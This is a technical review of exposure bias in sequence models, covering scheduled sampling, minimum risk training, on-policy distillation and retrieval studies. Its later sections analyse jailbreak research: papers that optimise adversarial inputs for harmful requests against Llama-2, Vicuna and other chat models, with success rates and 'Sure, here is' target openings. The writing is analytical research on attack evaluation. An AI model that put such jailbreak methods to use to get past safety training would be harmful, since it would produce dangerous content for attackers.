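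A model can also have good coverage despite a very high loss, because assigning zero probability to a single possible text makes the expected loss infinite but may hardly affect coverage. If one text in 1,000 is of a rare kind, a training set of 100 texts will contain none of them about 90% of the time, and a model that then rules such texts out misses only 0.1% of what people write. *The Coverage Principle* proves more generally that, in the ideal case where one of the available models matches the data exactly, training on the log loss can give good coverage even when the total loss is very high. Its bound on coverage also doesn't depend explicitly on length. In the graph experiments, the excess loss of fully trained models grew in proportion to the length of the task, while their coverage stayed about the same.

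Exposure bias does not cause any of these reversals. Both measures use the model's exact probabilities for complete responses, and sampling follows those same probabilities. The loss and the success rate diverge because the loss is an average over all reference responses, while the success rate depends on whether any good response is likely enough to appear. But coverage is much harder to measure than loss because its formula uses the true probability of each response, which researchers know in distillation but not for human writing.

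## Remedies for exposure bias and what their results show

If a model writes worse because it trained only on real histories, training it on histories it wrote itself should help. Researchers have tried this in many ways since 2015, and each attempt also tests how much harm exposure bias does. These tests rarely isolate its effect, because most remedies change more than the histories.

### Scheduled sampling

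Scheduled sampling, the method of Bengio and colleagues, works through each training text in order:

1. The model predicts the next token from the current history. The loss is the negative log-probability of the reference token, as usual.
2. A weighted coin decides which token joins the history. With probability ε it is the reference token, and otherwise it is the model's own, either sampled or its top choice.
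3. The model moves to the next position, where the target is the next reference token, whatever the history now contains.
4. After each batch of texts, the algorithm updates the model's weights and lowers ε according to a schedule.

Training starts with ε near 1, which is teacher forcing. Bengio and colleagues suggested three schedules for lowering ε. In the table, i is the number of updates so far, and the constants are illustrative.

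| Schedule | Formula for ε | Constants | Start | 5,000 updates | 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | max(m, k − ci) | m = 0.25, k = 1, c = 0.00008 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Exponential | kⁱ | k = 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Inverse sigmoid | k / (k + exp(i/k)) | k = 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

In image captioning, scheduled sampling raised BLEU-4 from 28.8 to 30.6, and the team's system ranked first in a 2015 captioning competition. As a control, Bengio and colleagues replaced reference words with words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. A model would hardly ever write such words, so they give it little practice with its own mistakes, but BLEU-4 still rose to 29.2. On CIDEr, another measure of overlap with human captions, random words raised the score from 89.5 to 90.9, more than half of the gain from scheduled sampling, which reached 92.1. Part of the benefit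 therefore comes from noise in the preceding words, whatever its source. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) suggests random replacement as perhaps the simplest remedy for exposure bias.

In a second task, writing out the grammatical structure of sentences, accuracy rose from 86.5 to 88.1 out of 100. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was a smaller mismatch between training and generation or less overfitting to the 40,000 training sentences.

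Their speech experiment is more informative because they measured errors both when the model was given the correct previous labels and when it was given its own predictions. The model had to label each short slice of a recording with the speech sound it belonged to, and recordings averaged about 300 slices.

| Training | Error rate with real histories | Error rate with the model's own histories |
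|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Scheduled sampling, ε from 0.9 to 0.5 | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| Scheduled sampling, ε from 0.25 to 0 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Own tokens only | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The two columns come from different sets of recordings, but that can hardly explain a threefold difference. The model trained with teacher forcing did badly once it had to rely on its own labels. Bengio and colleagues think it had learned to depend too much on the previous label, since a sound usually lasts for several slices, and too little on the audio. The model trained only on its own labels learned to ignore them and rely on the audio. These results are strong evidence of exposure bias in one task, but the remedy worked by making the model rely less on its earlier output. That suits speech recognition, where the audio contains the answer, but would be a serious fault in a model that has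 to write a coherent story.

### Huszár's objection

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling pushes models towards ignoring their history in general. The third step of the algorithm causes this because it keeps the same target after the history has changed. Suppose the reference is "It is raining" and the model replaces "It" with "Rain". The target for the third word is still "raining", so the model learns to write "Rain is raining".

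A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose half of all training texts are AA and half are BB, the model already writes A and B equally often as the first token, and ε is 0.5. A history of A can then arise in three ways:

| First token of the reference | What happened | Share of all cases | Target for the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The real A stayed | 25% | A |
| A | The model's own A replaced it | 12.5% | A |
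| B | The model's own A replaced it | 12.5% | B |

After an A, the target is A in 75% of cases, so the model with the lowest loss predicts A with probability 75%. The same holds for B. A quarter of the texts sampled from this model are therefore AB or BA, which never occur in the data. With teacher forcing, the model would have learned to produce only AA and BB.

In general, if the model's first token already has the right distribution, the best prediction for the second token under scheduled sampling is

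ε × P(second token | first token) + (1 − ε) × P(second token)

As ε falls to zero, only the last term remains, and the model ignores the first token when it predicts the second. Half of the pairs in the example would then be wrong. In the extreme case Huszár describes, the network only counts positions and predicts tokens by how common they are at each one. More data or a larger model would not help, because the objective has the wrong optimum. Lamb and colleagues accepted this point when they proposed professor forcing.

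Huszár speculated that the flawed method had won a competition because training stopped before it reached the bad optimum. The flaw also matters less in some settings. In the example, greedy decoding still produces only AA or BB as long as ε is above zero, because it picks the 75% token over the 25% one. And if a source text or image already determines the second token, ignoring the first does no harm. Bengio and colleagues tested their method on captioning, parsing and speech recognition, which all have such a source, so their tests were less likely to expose the flaw.

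### Versions for transformers

Scheduled sampling has to generate tokens one at a time, so it can't use the parallel training that transformers allow. Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019) measured the slowdown on a small dialogue model in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*. Teacher forcing completed 47 training steps per second, while the original scheduled sampling algorithm completed 0.13.

*Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes a common workaround that runs each text through the model twice. The first pass uses teacher forcing to predict every position at once. Some of these predictions are then mixed into the real text, and the second pass computes the loss on the mixture. In the dialogue experiment, training with this method ran at 35 steps per second.

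With this shortcut, the model also trains on a mixture that contains no mistakes caused by earlier mistakes, because it predicts every token from a real history. The method can repeat the prediction step, so that later predictions are based on text that already contains the model's tokens. Duckworth and colleagues proved that if there are at least as many passes as tokens, and the model's tokens replace all the real ones, the resulting history is an ordinary sample from the model.

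More passes did not bring larger gains on the dialogue task, as they should have if realistic histories are what help. With half of the tokens replaced, the average BLEU score over five runs was 14.55 after one pass, 14.60 after two and 14.55 after ten, compared with 14.11 for teacher forcing. The abstract reports a gain of 1.6 BLEU, but the best average among the detailed results is 14.73, a gain of only 0.6.

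Duckworth and colleagues also trained two models to write summaries, scored here by ROUGE-2, the overlap in word pairs with a reference summary:

| Model and decoding method | Teacher forcing | Parallel scheduled sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, up to 500 tokens, greedy | 20.18 | 22.09 |
| Smaller model, up to 500 tokens, beam search | 24.74 | 25.19 |
| Larger model, up to 1,500 tokens, greedy | 29.25 | 29.42 |
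| Larger model, up to 1,500 tokens, beam search | 30.98 | 30.35 |

In the last two rows, the gain almost disappears with greedy decoding and becomes a loss with beam search, even though the texts are longer and give errors more room to accumulate. This fits Schmidt's argument that the mismatch shrinks as models improve, but the model and the text length changed together.

The clearest success was in generating small images pixel by pixel. A standard measure of distance from real images fell from 52.4 to 41.5 when half of the pixel values in the history were the model's own, but rose to 98.4 when all of them were. Huszár's objection should apply strongly here because earlier pixels largely determine the next one, yet the benefit evidently outweighed the damage at a moderate mixing rate.

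Later work on translation mostly changed which tokens to replace. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) replaces more of them towards the end of a sentence, where a model in use makes more errors. *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) bases the choice on the model's confidence. Lin and colleagues set the number of replacements according to how accurately the model predicts each training text. They also added an imitation loss, the KL divergence between the model's prediction after the real history and its prediction after the mixed one.

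Together these two changes raised BLEU by 0.9 for translation from English to German and by 0.5 for English to French. On the German validation data, BLEU was 26.70 with teacher forcing, 26.84 with replaced tokens alone, and 27.14 with the imitation loss as well. Training the model on its own tokens therefore added only 0.14 points by itself. The imitation loss added another 0.30 points, but it also trains the model on a full set of probabilities, which, as Lin and colleagues point out, includes synonyms that a single reference word leaves out. This could help even without any exposure bias.

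In scheduled sampling, the learning signal also can't pass through the choice of a token. If the model's fifth token ruins its sixth, the loss on the sixth can't train the model to choose a different fifth. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) cites a similar 2017 critique, which found that the method doesn't distinguish a local error from one that causes others. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by feeding the network a weighted blend of its most likely words, through which the signal can pass. They report gains on several tasks, especially on measures that score whole texts, even though their method introduces another mismatch between training and use. The network is trained on blends but receives single words in use, because Yuan and colleagues found that it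 produces better text that way.

### Training on whole texts

Some methods avoid Huszár's objection by dropping the token-by-token target when the model runs freely. In professor forcing, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the main network's behaviour on real histories from its behaviour on its own. The main network trains on the usual loss and also learns to make the discriminator misclassify. Text GANs (generative adversarial networks) apply the same adversarial training to the output. A generator writes complete texts, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones.

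Lin and colleagues say such methods are unstable and hard to train, and still struggle to beat teacher forcing. He and colleagues' experiments with ScratchGAN show that removing the mismatch is not enough to produce good text.

Reinforcement learning is another remedy. The model writes a complete text and receives a reward based on, for example, its BLEU score or whether its final answer is correct. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, makes every token of the text more probable if the reward was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. Since the model wrote all the tokens, it trains on histories it produced itself. The same is true when developers train a reasoning model with rewards for correct answers, whether or not they intend to reduce exposure bias.

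Ranzato and colleagues used this approach in their remedy, MIXER. It begins with teacher forcing, then applies REINFORCE to the last few tokens of each text and gradually extends it towards the beginning. The early training matters because a random model would almost never write anything that earned a useful reward. Yuan and colleagues note that learning is still slow because the model can choose among so many tokens at each step. A reward also carries little information, since a solution of 1,000 tokens may get a single number that doesn't show where it went wrong.

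A higher score after reinforcement learning is weak evidence about exposure bias. Training on a reward such as BLEU also removes the mismatch between the training loss and the evaluation metric, which Yuan and colleagues call evaluation bias, so we can't tell from the score which of the two mismatches mattered.

### Hallucinated translations

Minimum risk training has the same ambiguity, but one study of it went well beyond comparing scores. The method minimises the expected badness of the model's own translations:

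risk = Σ P(candidate | source) × Δ(candidate, reference)

The sum is over possible translations, and Δ measures how far each one is from the reference. There are too many possible translations to list, so the method samples a few and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. If two samples have rescaled probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and Δ values of 0.8 and 0.2, the risk is 0.62. Swapping their probabilities would lower it to 0.38, so training shifts probability towards the better translation.

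Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, used minimum risk training to test whether exposure bias contributes to hallucination. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. One model, trained on medical texts, translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it". After minimum risk training, it translated the sentence as "We have found it".

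They first trained transformers with teacher forcing and then continued with minimum risk training, using four sampled translations per sentence and a Δ based on BLEU. The samples did not include the reference, so the model saw only its own histories in this second stage. They trained the main model only on medical texts but also tested it on IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles.

| German to English | Teacher forcing | After minimum risk training |
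|---|---|---|
| BLEU on medical texts | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| BLEU on the other subjects | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Hallucinations on the other subjects | 33% | 26% |

The extra training made no difference on medical texts, where only about 1% of the translations were hallucinations. A German-to-Romansh model showed the same pattern. It didn't improve on legal texts, the kind it was trained on, but gained 0.7 BLEU on blogs. On a third dataset, where the training and test texts covered the same subject, BLEU rose by 0.5.

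Two native German speakers checked 500 translations from each system on unfamiliar subjects for hallucinations. They agreed only moderately, but the reduction in hallucinations was statistically significant. It also seems to be more than a side effect of better translation. Label smoothing, a standard technique that keeps a model from becoming too certain, raised BLEU on unfamiliar subjects from 9.7 to 11.2 but lowered the hallucination rate only from 35% to 33%. Minimum risk training without label smoothing raised BLEU less, to 10.2, but lowered the hallucination rate more, to 29%.

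To look for a mechanism, Wang and Sennrich paired each source sentence with its correct translation and a "distractor", an unrelated medical sentence of the same length. They computed token probabilities with teacher forcing, so the model predicted each distractor token from the source and the distractor's own earlier tokens. On unfamiliar subjects, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave the next token of either sentence about the same probability. Such a model has little chance of recovering from a wrong start, because the earlier tokens influence its predictions more than the source does. Minimum risk training widened the probability gap between correct translations and distractors at later positions.

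This also helps explain why larger beams can make translation worse. A larger beam keeps more of the unlikely openings, including those of unrelated sentences, which can then catch up in probability after the first few tokens. With label smoothing, the hallucination rate rose from 27% under greedy decoding to 39% with a beam of 50. After minimum risk training, it rose from 24% to 32%. The greedy figures come from 200 translations per system, so the difference between 27% and 24% is six translations.

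The study gives good evidence that models rely too much on their histories when the source is unfamiliar, but it is less clear that training on real histories causes this. Minimum risk training changed the histories, but it also replaced the token loss with a whole-sentence measure and added further training. About a quarter of the translations on unfamiliar subjects were still hallucinations afterwards, so Wang and Sennrich are right to call exposure bias only "partially to blame". A more direct test would have been to give the teacher-forced model the first few words of the correct translation and count how many hallucinations disappeared.

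### From DAgger to on-policy distillation

DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, predates scheduled sampling and does not have the flaw that Huszár identified. In each round, the learner acts by itself, an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the learner trains on these labels together with all the earlier ones. If the learner writes B where the reference has A, the expert's label for the next token is B, because BB is a valid text. The label depends on what the learner has written, so the model never learns to write BA.

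For human writing, this would require a person who could continue any half-finished text the model produced. In distillation, the teacher model can do that job cheaply. On-policy distillation works as follows:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. The student's weights change so that its probabilities at those positions move closer to the teacher's.

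Wang and colleagues, who described how a teacher's predictions drift on student text, write the losses of ordinary and on-policy distillation as

ordinary loss = average over the teacher's histories of KL(teacher ‖ student)

on-policy loss = average over the student's histories of KL(student ‖ teacher)

Each KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. The second loss gives the student feedback at every token, unlike a single reward for the whole response. It also reaches its minimum of zero when the student matches the teacher exactly.

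By the chain rule, the on-policy loss summed over positions equals the KL divergence from the student's distribution over complete texts to the teacher's. Huszár recommended this direction in 2015 for models meant to produce natural-looking output. He thought that teacher forcing makes models spread probability too widely, whereas this direction penalizes them for writing anything unrealistic. He considered it impractical because it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes. Distillation uses the teacher's probabilities in place of the true ones.

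The two losses therefore differ in their divergence as well as their histories. In the earlier example, where a teacher gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and a student gives them 0.99 and 0.01, KL(teacher ‖ student) is 1.61 and has no upper limit, whereas KL(student ‖ teacher) is 0.64 and can't exceed 0.69 for this teacher. The on-policy loss thus lets a student settle on one good continuation and neglect others, which suits a small model that can't imitate everything. This could improve the student's answers even if it had no trouble with its own histories. To isolate the effect of the histories, researchers would have to use the same divergence on both kinds of text.

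Wang and colleagues propose a compromise called MOTAB. The student writes a solution step by step while the teacher computes the average token probability of each step. If that average falls below a threshold, the method goes back to the last step before the solution went wrong, and the teacher continues from there. The threshold is lower where the teacher's predictions are uncertain, since several continuations may be acceptable. The training text keeps the student's bad steps and adds the teacher's correction after them, so the student trains on realistic mistakes and how to recover from them.

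This improved three student models' scores on reasoning tests by about 3% on average, with the same two teachers as in the drift measurements. The gain is consistent with exposure bias, but the training texts also demonstrate how to notice and correct an error, a skill that a model could apply equally well to someone else's flawed solution.

### What a gain has to look like

Suppose a model makes errors on 20% of tokens with real histories and on 30% with its own, and a remedy lowers these rates to 16% and 24%. The model now writes better text, but its error rate is still 1.5 times as high on its own histories, so the remedy improved the model in general without reducing the relative effect of the mismatch. Evidence for exposure bias requires a proportionally larger improvement on the model's own histories than on real ones, ideally measured on the same set of histories before and after the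 remedy.

A remedy's failure also proves little about whether exposure bias does harm. Even if it does, scheduled sampling can fail because its targets don't fit the histories, and reinforcement learning can fail because the reward is too sparse. Two studies from late 2026, which appear to reach opposite conclusions, illustrate the difficulty of interpreting both successes and failures.

### Two retrieval studies

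Both studies concern search systems for questions that need several pieces of evidence. The system finds one passage, adds it to the question, and uses the combined text to search for the next. The history consists of passages instead of tokens. Teacher forcing trains each step with the correct earlier passages, but when the system is in use, a wrong passage stays in the query for all later steps.

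Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, trained a retriever with 0.6 billion parameters on questions that need two to four passages. With teacher forcing, 70% of the histories for four-passage questions that were still incomplete contained a wrong passage by the third step, and 89% did by the fourth.

They then applied a version of DAgger. In each round of training, the current retriever runs on all the training questions, and the histories it produces replace half of the correct ones. The target is always the earliest correct passage that is still missing, so it remains valid after the retriever makes a mistake. The share of questions for which the retriever found all the evidence within its first five passages rose from 44.6% to 50.5%.

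To find out where the gain came from, Qiu and colleagues tested both retrievers on the same 3,403 histories, all produced by the teacher-forced one:

| Wrong passages in the history | Teacher forcing | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| One | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 14.5% | 29.2% |

Each figure is the rate at which a retriever found a missing passage in the next step. The improvement is concentrated where we would expect it if exposure bias were the problem, whereas a general improvement in search would have raised the first row more.

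However, most of the drop from the first row to the others comes from question difficulty rather than exposure bias. Mistakes happen mainly on hard questions, which stay hard after the mistake is gone. When Qiu and colleagues deleted the wrong passages from the histories that contained them and ran the search again, the teacher-forced retriever's success rate rose from 20.8% to 32.1%, only about a quarter of the way to the 67.0% it reached on histories that had been correct from the start. The same deletion raised the on-policy retriever's success rate only from 33.1% to 35.3%, so training had removed most of the harm that wrong passages did.

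In further controls, artificially inserting wrong passages, in matching numbers, raised the main score from 44.6% to 47.9%, a little over half of the full gain. Histories that the retriever produced only once, before training, raised it slightly more, to 48.4%. The full gain appeared only when the histories were updated as the retriever learned. Part of the gain came from the wrong answers that training contrasts with the right one, because these also depend on the history. When Qiu and colleagues gave both methods the same pool of wrong answers, the advantage shrank from 5.9 to 3.8 points.

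Each of these controls used a single training run. Five other runs of the on-policy method averaged 49.3%, so differences of one or two points between the variants may be chance. The differences on fixed histories are much larger, so of all the remedies, this one gives the best-controlled demonstration that a model's own mistakes do harm and that practice on them helps.

By contrast, Hu and Ji (2026) found in *S2LMR* that training a retriever on histories it had predicted itself made it less reliable on very long texts. They compared it with a matched retriever trained on correct histories, on a task that requires picking out three related facts. At the training length of about 2,000 tokens, the two scored within 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. For the retriever trained on its own predictions, the success rate at finding all three facts fell from 99.4% to 88.0% as the text grew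 from 100 passages to 400,000. Its failure rate at the first retrieval step ("hop 1") rose from 0.4% to 10%, while the other retriever's stayed below 3%.

Hu and Ji conclude that noisy histories do more harm in training than the mismatch does in use. The hops are numbered inconsistently in the paper, but if "hop 1" means the first pick, the history was still empty then. In that case, the difference can't reflect how well either retriever copes with earlier mistakes. Training on predicted histories must have made the retriever worse at matching questions to passages, and this showed up on the long text because it contains many more similar passages.

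The two results are compatible because the retrievers made mistakes at very different rates. On the questions of Qiu and colleagues, later histories usually contained a mistake, so training on such histories could help a lot. On Hu and Ji's task, a good retriever almost always picks the right passage, so its own histories are nearly identical to the correct ones. Their comparison also kept the two best candidates at each step of training. At least one of the two must depart from the reference chain, so even a nearly perfect retriever would train on wrong histories about half the time, far more often than they would occur in use.

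## Studies that found low loss without attack success

The idea that exposure bias makes low-loss attacks fail comes mainly from Liao and Sun's *AmpleGCG* (2024). They studied a 2023 attack method that tries many candidate inputs for a harmful request and keeps the one with the lowest teacher-forced loss on a target opening. They concluded that the loss is not a good guide to which candidates work. They mainly tested Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, which had weaker safety training. Both models date from 2023 and are several generations behind current ones.

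### Successes and failures for one request

Liao and Sun drew one request at random from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and plotted the loss of the candidates tried on Llama-2, marking which ones succeeded. The model generated responses of up to 100 tokens with greedy decoding. A response generally counted as a success only if it contained none of a list of phrases typical of refusals and a model trained to rate harmfulness judged it harmful. Some candidates with a low loss failed, and many with higher losses succeeded at each step of the search, though candidates with a lower loss were still more likely to succeed.

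One request can show that exceptions exist, but not how common they are. The candidates were also nearly identical, since those from the same step differed in a single token. If one worked, many similar candidates probably did too, so thousands of points on the plot may represent only a few independent observations.

A plot for Vicuna showed more successes, but Liao and Sun did not calculate how well the loss predicted success on either model. One way to do this would be to repeatedly pick a random successful candidate and a random failed one for the same request, and count how often the successful one had the lower loss. A result of 50% would mean that the loss predicted success no better than chance, and 100% would mean that the successful candidate always had the lower loss.

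### One input against thousands

Liao and Sun then compared two ways of counting success on 30 requests. They first tested only the lowest-loss candidate for each request, then tested all candidates and counted the request as a success if any of them worked.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests where the lowest-loss candidate succeeded | 20% | 93% |
| Requests where at least one candidate succeeded | 77% | 100% |
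| Average number of successful candidates, for requests that had any | 12,321 | 46,205 |

The rise from 20% to 77% compares one attempt with roughly 200,000, so it does not show how poorly the loss identifies successful candidates. If each candidate independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, at least one of 192,000 candidates would still succeed for 85% of requests. A rise of this size could therefore occur whether the loss predicted success well, poorly or not at all.

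The last row of the table allows a fairer comparison, which shows that the loss was clearly informative on both models. For Llama-2, 23 requests averaged 12,321 successes each, or about 283,000 in total. The paper gives two different figures for the number of candidates per request, so the total for 30 requests is either 5.8 or 7.7 million. A random candidate would have succeeded about 4 or 5% of the time, compared with 20% for the candidate with the lowest loss. That 20% is six successes in 30, a small sample with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 37%, but even the lower end is about twice the random rate. For Vicuna, the random rate was between 36% and 72%, compared with 93% for the lowest-loss candidate.

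For 17 of the 30 requests, the lowest-loss candidate failed on Llama-2 while at least one other candidate succeeded. For another seven, every candidate failed, so the choice among them made no difference.

Liao and Sun repeated the comparison on 100 other requests. The lowest-loss candidate succeeded on 1% of them, and at least one candidate succeeded on 16%. These rates are weak evidence about typical requests, because Liao and Sun had picked 56 of the 100 from a group for which every candidate had already failed.

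### Token ranks in the failed attempts

To find out why low-loss candidates fail, Liao and Sun collected some that had failed on Llama-2 and ran the model over the target opening with teacher forcing. At each position, they recorded the target token's rank among all the tokens the model could have written. The first target token, an affirmative word such as "Sure", ranked far lower than the later ones, which were at or near the top. When the model wrote freely, it began with a word such as "Sorry" and continued with a refusal.

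A token's rank sets a lower limit on its loss. If a token ranks 100th, 99 others are at least as probable, so its probability is at most 1% and its loss is at least 4.6. In a 20-token target, a loss of 4.6 adds only 0.23 to the average, so the average can stay low despite one improbable token, as it did with input B in the earlier example. But the summed loss is still at least 4.6, so the model should rarely write the opening. The loss was low only as an average or compared with other candidates.

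These failures were also certain to show some gap at the first position, because with greedy decoding a response can start with "Sorry" only if the first target token did not rank first. The experiment could only show how large that gap was and whether the later tokens ranked any better.

The later tokens may be easy to predict, and so rank near the top, even without the optimised text. After "Sure, here is how to", the target opening repeats the user's request, which the model can copy from the prompt. Measuring the ranks for the request alone would have settled this.

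A more serious gap is that all the ranks come from failed inputs. Liao and Sun found about 283,000 successful inputs for Llama-2 in the 30-request experiment and could have computed the ranks for any of them with one pass through the model. The first-token loss would be a good predictor of success if "Sure" ranked first in nearly all the successes and far down in nearly all the failures. It would predict much less if the model often complied with a different first word, because "Sure" would then rank low in many successes too.

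Without this comparison, it is also unclear why some inputs with a higher loss succeed. A high loss on the first token can explain only why a low-loss input fails. If the later tokens add almost no loss for any input, the total loss is nearly the same as the first-token loss, and both rank the inputs in nearly the same order. A successful input with a higher total must then differ from the failures in some other way. Its loss might fall mostly on later tokens, or the model might have complied using words other than the target text.

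The ranks may also come from a single request. Liao and Sun say the failures they examined are the ones marked in their loss plot, which covers one request. These inputs are also closely related, because each was the lowest-loss candidate at some step and became the starting point for the next.

### From "related to" to "due to"

In their main text, Liao and Sun call the pattern "related to" exposure bias, citing the 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues, but in an appendix they write of failures "due to exposure bias". The token ranks support at most the weaker claim, that the pattern and exposure bias are related.

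At the first position, the response is still empty, so the model has the same context whether it is being scored with teacher forcing or writing freely. A mismatch in context therefore cannot have caused the refusal to begin. The mismatch starts at the second token, where the loss is computed as if the model had written "Sure" although it wrote "Sorry". Liao and Sun are right that the low loss on the later tokens then gives no information about what the model will write.

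The high ranks suggest that the model would have completed the target opening if it had got past the first word. They don't show what it would have written next, so it is harder to say whether the attack would have succeeded.

Liao and Sun also tried giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss, and report that this did not remove the failures well. They give no figures, so the change may have helped a little or not at all. Extra weight should help if an uneven loss is the only problem, but the first word of a compliant response may be hard to make likely in a model trained to refuse, however much weight it gets. The result is even weaker evidence about exposure bias, because a reweighted loss still conditions each token on the preceding target text.

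### Zhou and Wang's "token shift"

*Don't Say No* (Zhou and Wang, 2024) found a similar gap with a different design, in which each input was used for many requests and so had a success rate instead of a single success or failure. Among the candidates from the last step of the search, the one with the lowest average loss did not have the highest success rate. This was true whether success was judged by a list of refusal phrases or by HarmBench, a language model trained to classify responses.

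A success rate over many requests is a better test of whether loss predicts attack success than one verdict on one request. However, candidates from the same step are nearly identical and probably have similar losses, so chance can strongly affect which one scores highest. If two candidates would each succeed on half of all possible requests, their measured rates on 100 requests would each have a standard error of five percentage points, and the one with the slightly higher loss would often have the higher measured rate. The loss could therefore predict success well over its full range and still fail to identify the most successful candidate in such a narrow group.

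Zhou and Wang hypothesize that the cause is "token shift", in which the average loss is low but the model is still likely to start with the wrong tokens. They cite Liao and Sun, who had already used the phrase in an appendix. Zhou and Wang do not report losses for individual tokens in their pilot experiment, so the experiment does not confirm that the first token was at fault.

They also tried a modified loss meant to give earlier tokens more weight. With this loss, the lowest-loss candidate in the last step was also the most successful, which seems to conflict with the experience of Liao and Sun. But the loss also included a second term aimed at refusals, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. The effect of the weighting is also unclear, because the printed formula multiplies each token's probability by a fixed number, which adds the same constant to every input's loss and leaves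 their order unchanged.

Later in 2024, *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues) reported that both papers attribute the gap between loss and success to exposure bias. This is accurate for Liao and Sun, but the term does not appear in the main text or reference list of the October 2024 version of Zhou and Wang's paper. In an earlier version, Zhou and Wang only doubt that the usual loss is the right target, and they cite Liao and Sun for evidence. A later version with four more authors, *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025), does not mention exposure bias in its abstract either, though the abstract says the paper identifies why the usual loss is "suboptimal". Only Liao and Sun's paper is therefore a source for the exposure-bias explanation here, although later readers may count both.

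Zhu and colleagues also use "exposure bias" in a narrower sense, for target openings that never appear because the loss on their first token is too high. They distinguish these cases from most of their own failures, in which the model wrote the opening but gave no useful answer. They cite Bengio and colleagues and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* for the general idea. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* defines exposure bias in terms of accumulating errors, and a refusal that starts at the first token does not fit that definition well.

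### The judges' verdicts

A judge that made mistakes would create exceptions even if the loss predicted the model's behaviour perfectly. Zhou and Wang compared several judges with human labels and found that their list of refusal phrases matched the labels on 74% of the responses, and HarmBench on 80%. The two judges could also give very different success rates for the same attack. With inputs optimised on the usual loss, the rate on Llama-2-13B was 24% with the phrase list and 53% with HarmBench. On Llama-3.1-8B, the phrase list gave the higher rate, 56% against 40%.

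The phrase list that Liao and Sun used may cause some inputs with a low loss to count as failures. The list includes "illegal", and a response that contained any listed phrase did not count as a success. The target opening repeats the request, so if the request contains "illegally", the opening contains a listed phrase. An input that made the model write this opening perfectly would then count as a failure, while one that led the model to comply in other words might count as a success. Zhou and Wang list this kind of error among the weaknesses of phrase matching.

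That flaw can't explain the failures for which Liao and Sun report token ranks, because in those cases the model opened with a refusal. Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 responses by hand and found that three common judges, including HarmBench, never mistook a direct refusal for a success. The judges erred on responses that were incomplete or did not really answer the request.

The successes with a higher loss are less certain. Liao and Sun stopped each response at 100 tokens, and Zhou and Wang warn that a judge who sees only the start of a response may miss a later refusal. Some inputs that seemed to succeed despite a higher loss may have produced responses with a later refusal, but Liao and Sun did not check by hand how many did.

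## Tests of exposure bias against other explanations

A low-loss input can fail for at least four reasons. The model may depart from the target at the first word and continue its own refusal, which Liao and Sun call exposure bias. It may write the whole target opening and still give no useful answer. The judge may misclassify the response. Or decoding may happen to produce a refusal when many of the model's other possible responses would have complied.

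Researchers can partly separate these explanations by reading how the failed responses begin. They can also use a forced opening, a test in which they supply the target opening and let the model continue on its own.

| Explanation | How failed responses begin | Effect of a forced opening | Other prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure bias | With a refusal or another departure from the target | Ends the failures | Few failures remain once the model writes the opening itself |
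| The target opening does not ensure compliance | With the target opening | Leaves most failures in place | Failures stay common even at a very low loss |
| Judge error | In any way | Does not make the judge more accurate | People who read the same responses reach other verdicts |
| Choice of decoding | With a departure that another decoding method would often avoid | Ends the failures that began with a departure | The same input succeeds in other samples |

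If exposure bias is the whole cause of failed attacks, the failed responses should begin with a refusal, and forcing the model to begin with the target opening should make the attacks succeed. This test can rule out exposure bias as the whole cause but can't establish it, because forcing the opening would also fix other kinds of failure. For example, the input's only problem might be a high loss on the first token, or greedy decoding might select "Sorry" because it is slightly more probable than "Sure".

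### Eight hundred responses labelled by hand

Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 responses from four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2) to inputs optimised for 50 harmful requests. All the inputs had the usual "Sure, here is" target. They counted a response as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. They sorted the failures into direct refusals, incomplete answers (for example, one that repeats the request and stops) and unfaithful answers, which go off topic or turn the request into a joke.

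About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but they failed in different ways. Llama-2 gave unfaithful answers 24% of the time and never gave incomplete ones, so about two thirds of its responses were direct refusals. Gemma-2 rarely refused outright and nearly always gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer.

The Llama-2 result fits the refusals Liao and Sun saw on the same model. Newer models more often wrote the target opening but then gave no real answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained these models to correct themselves after such an opening.

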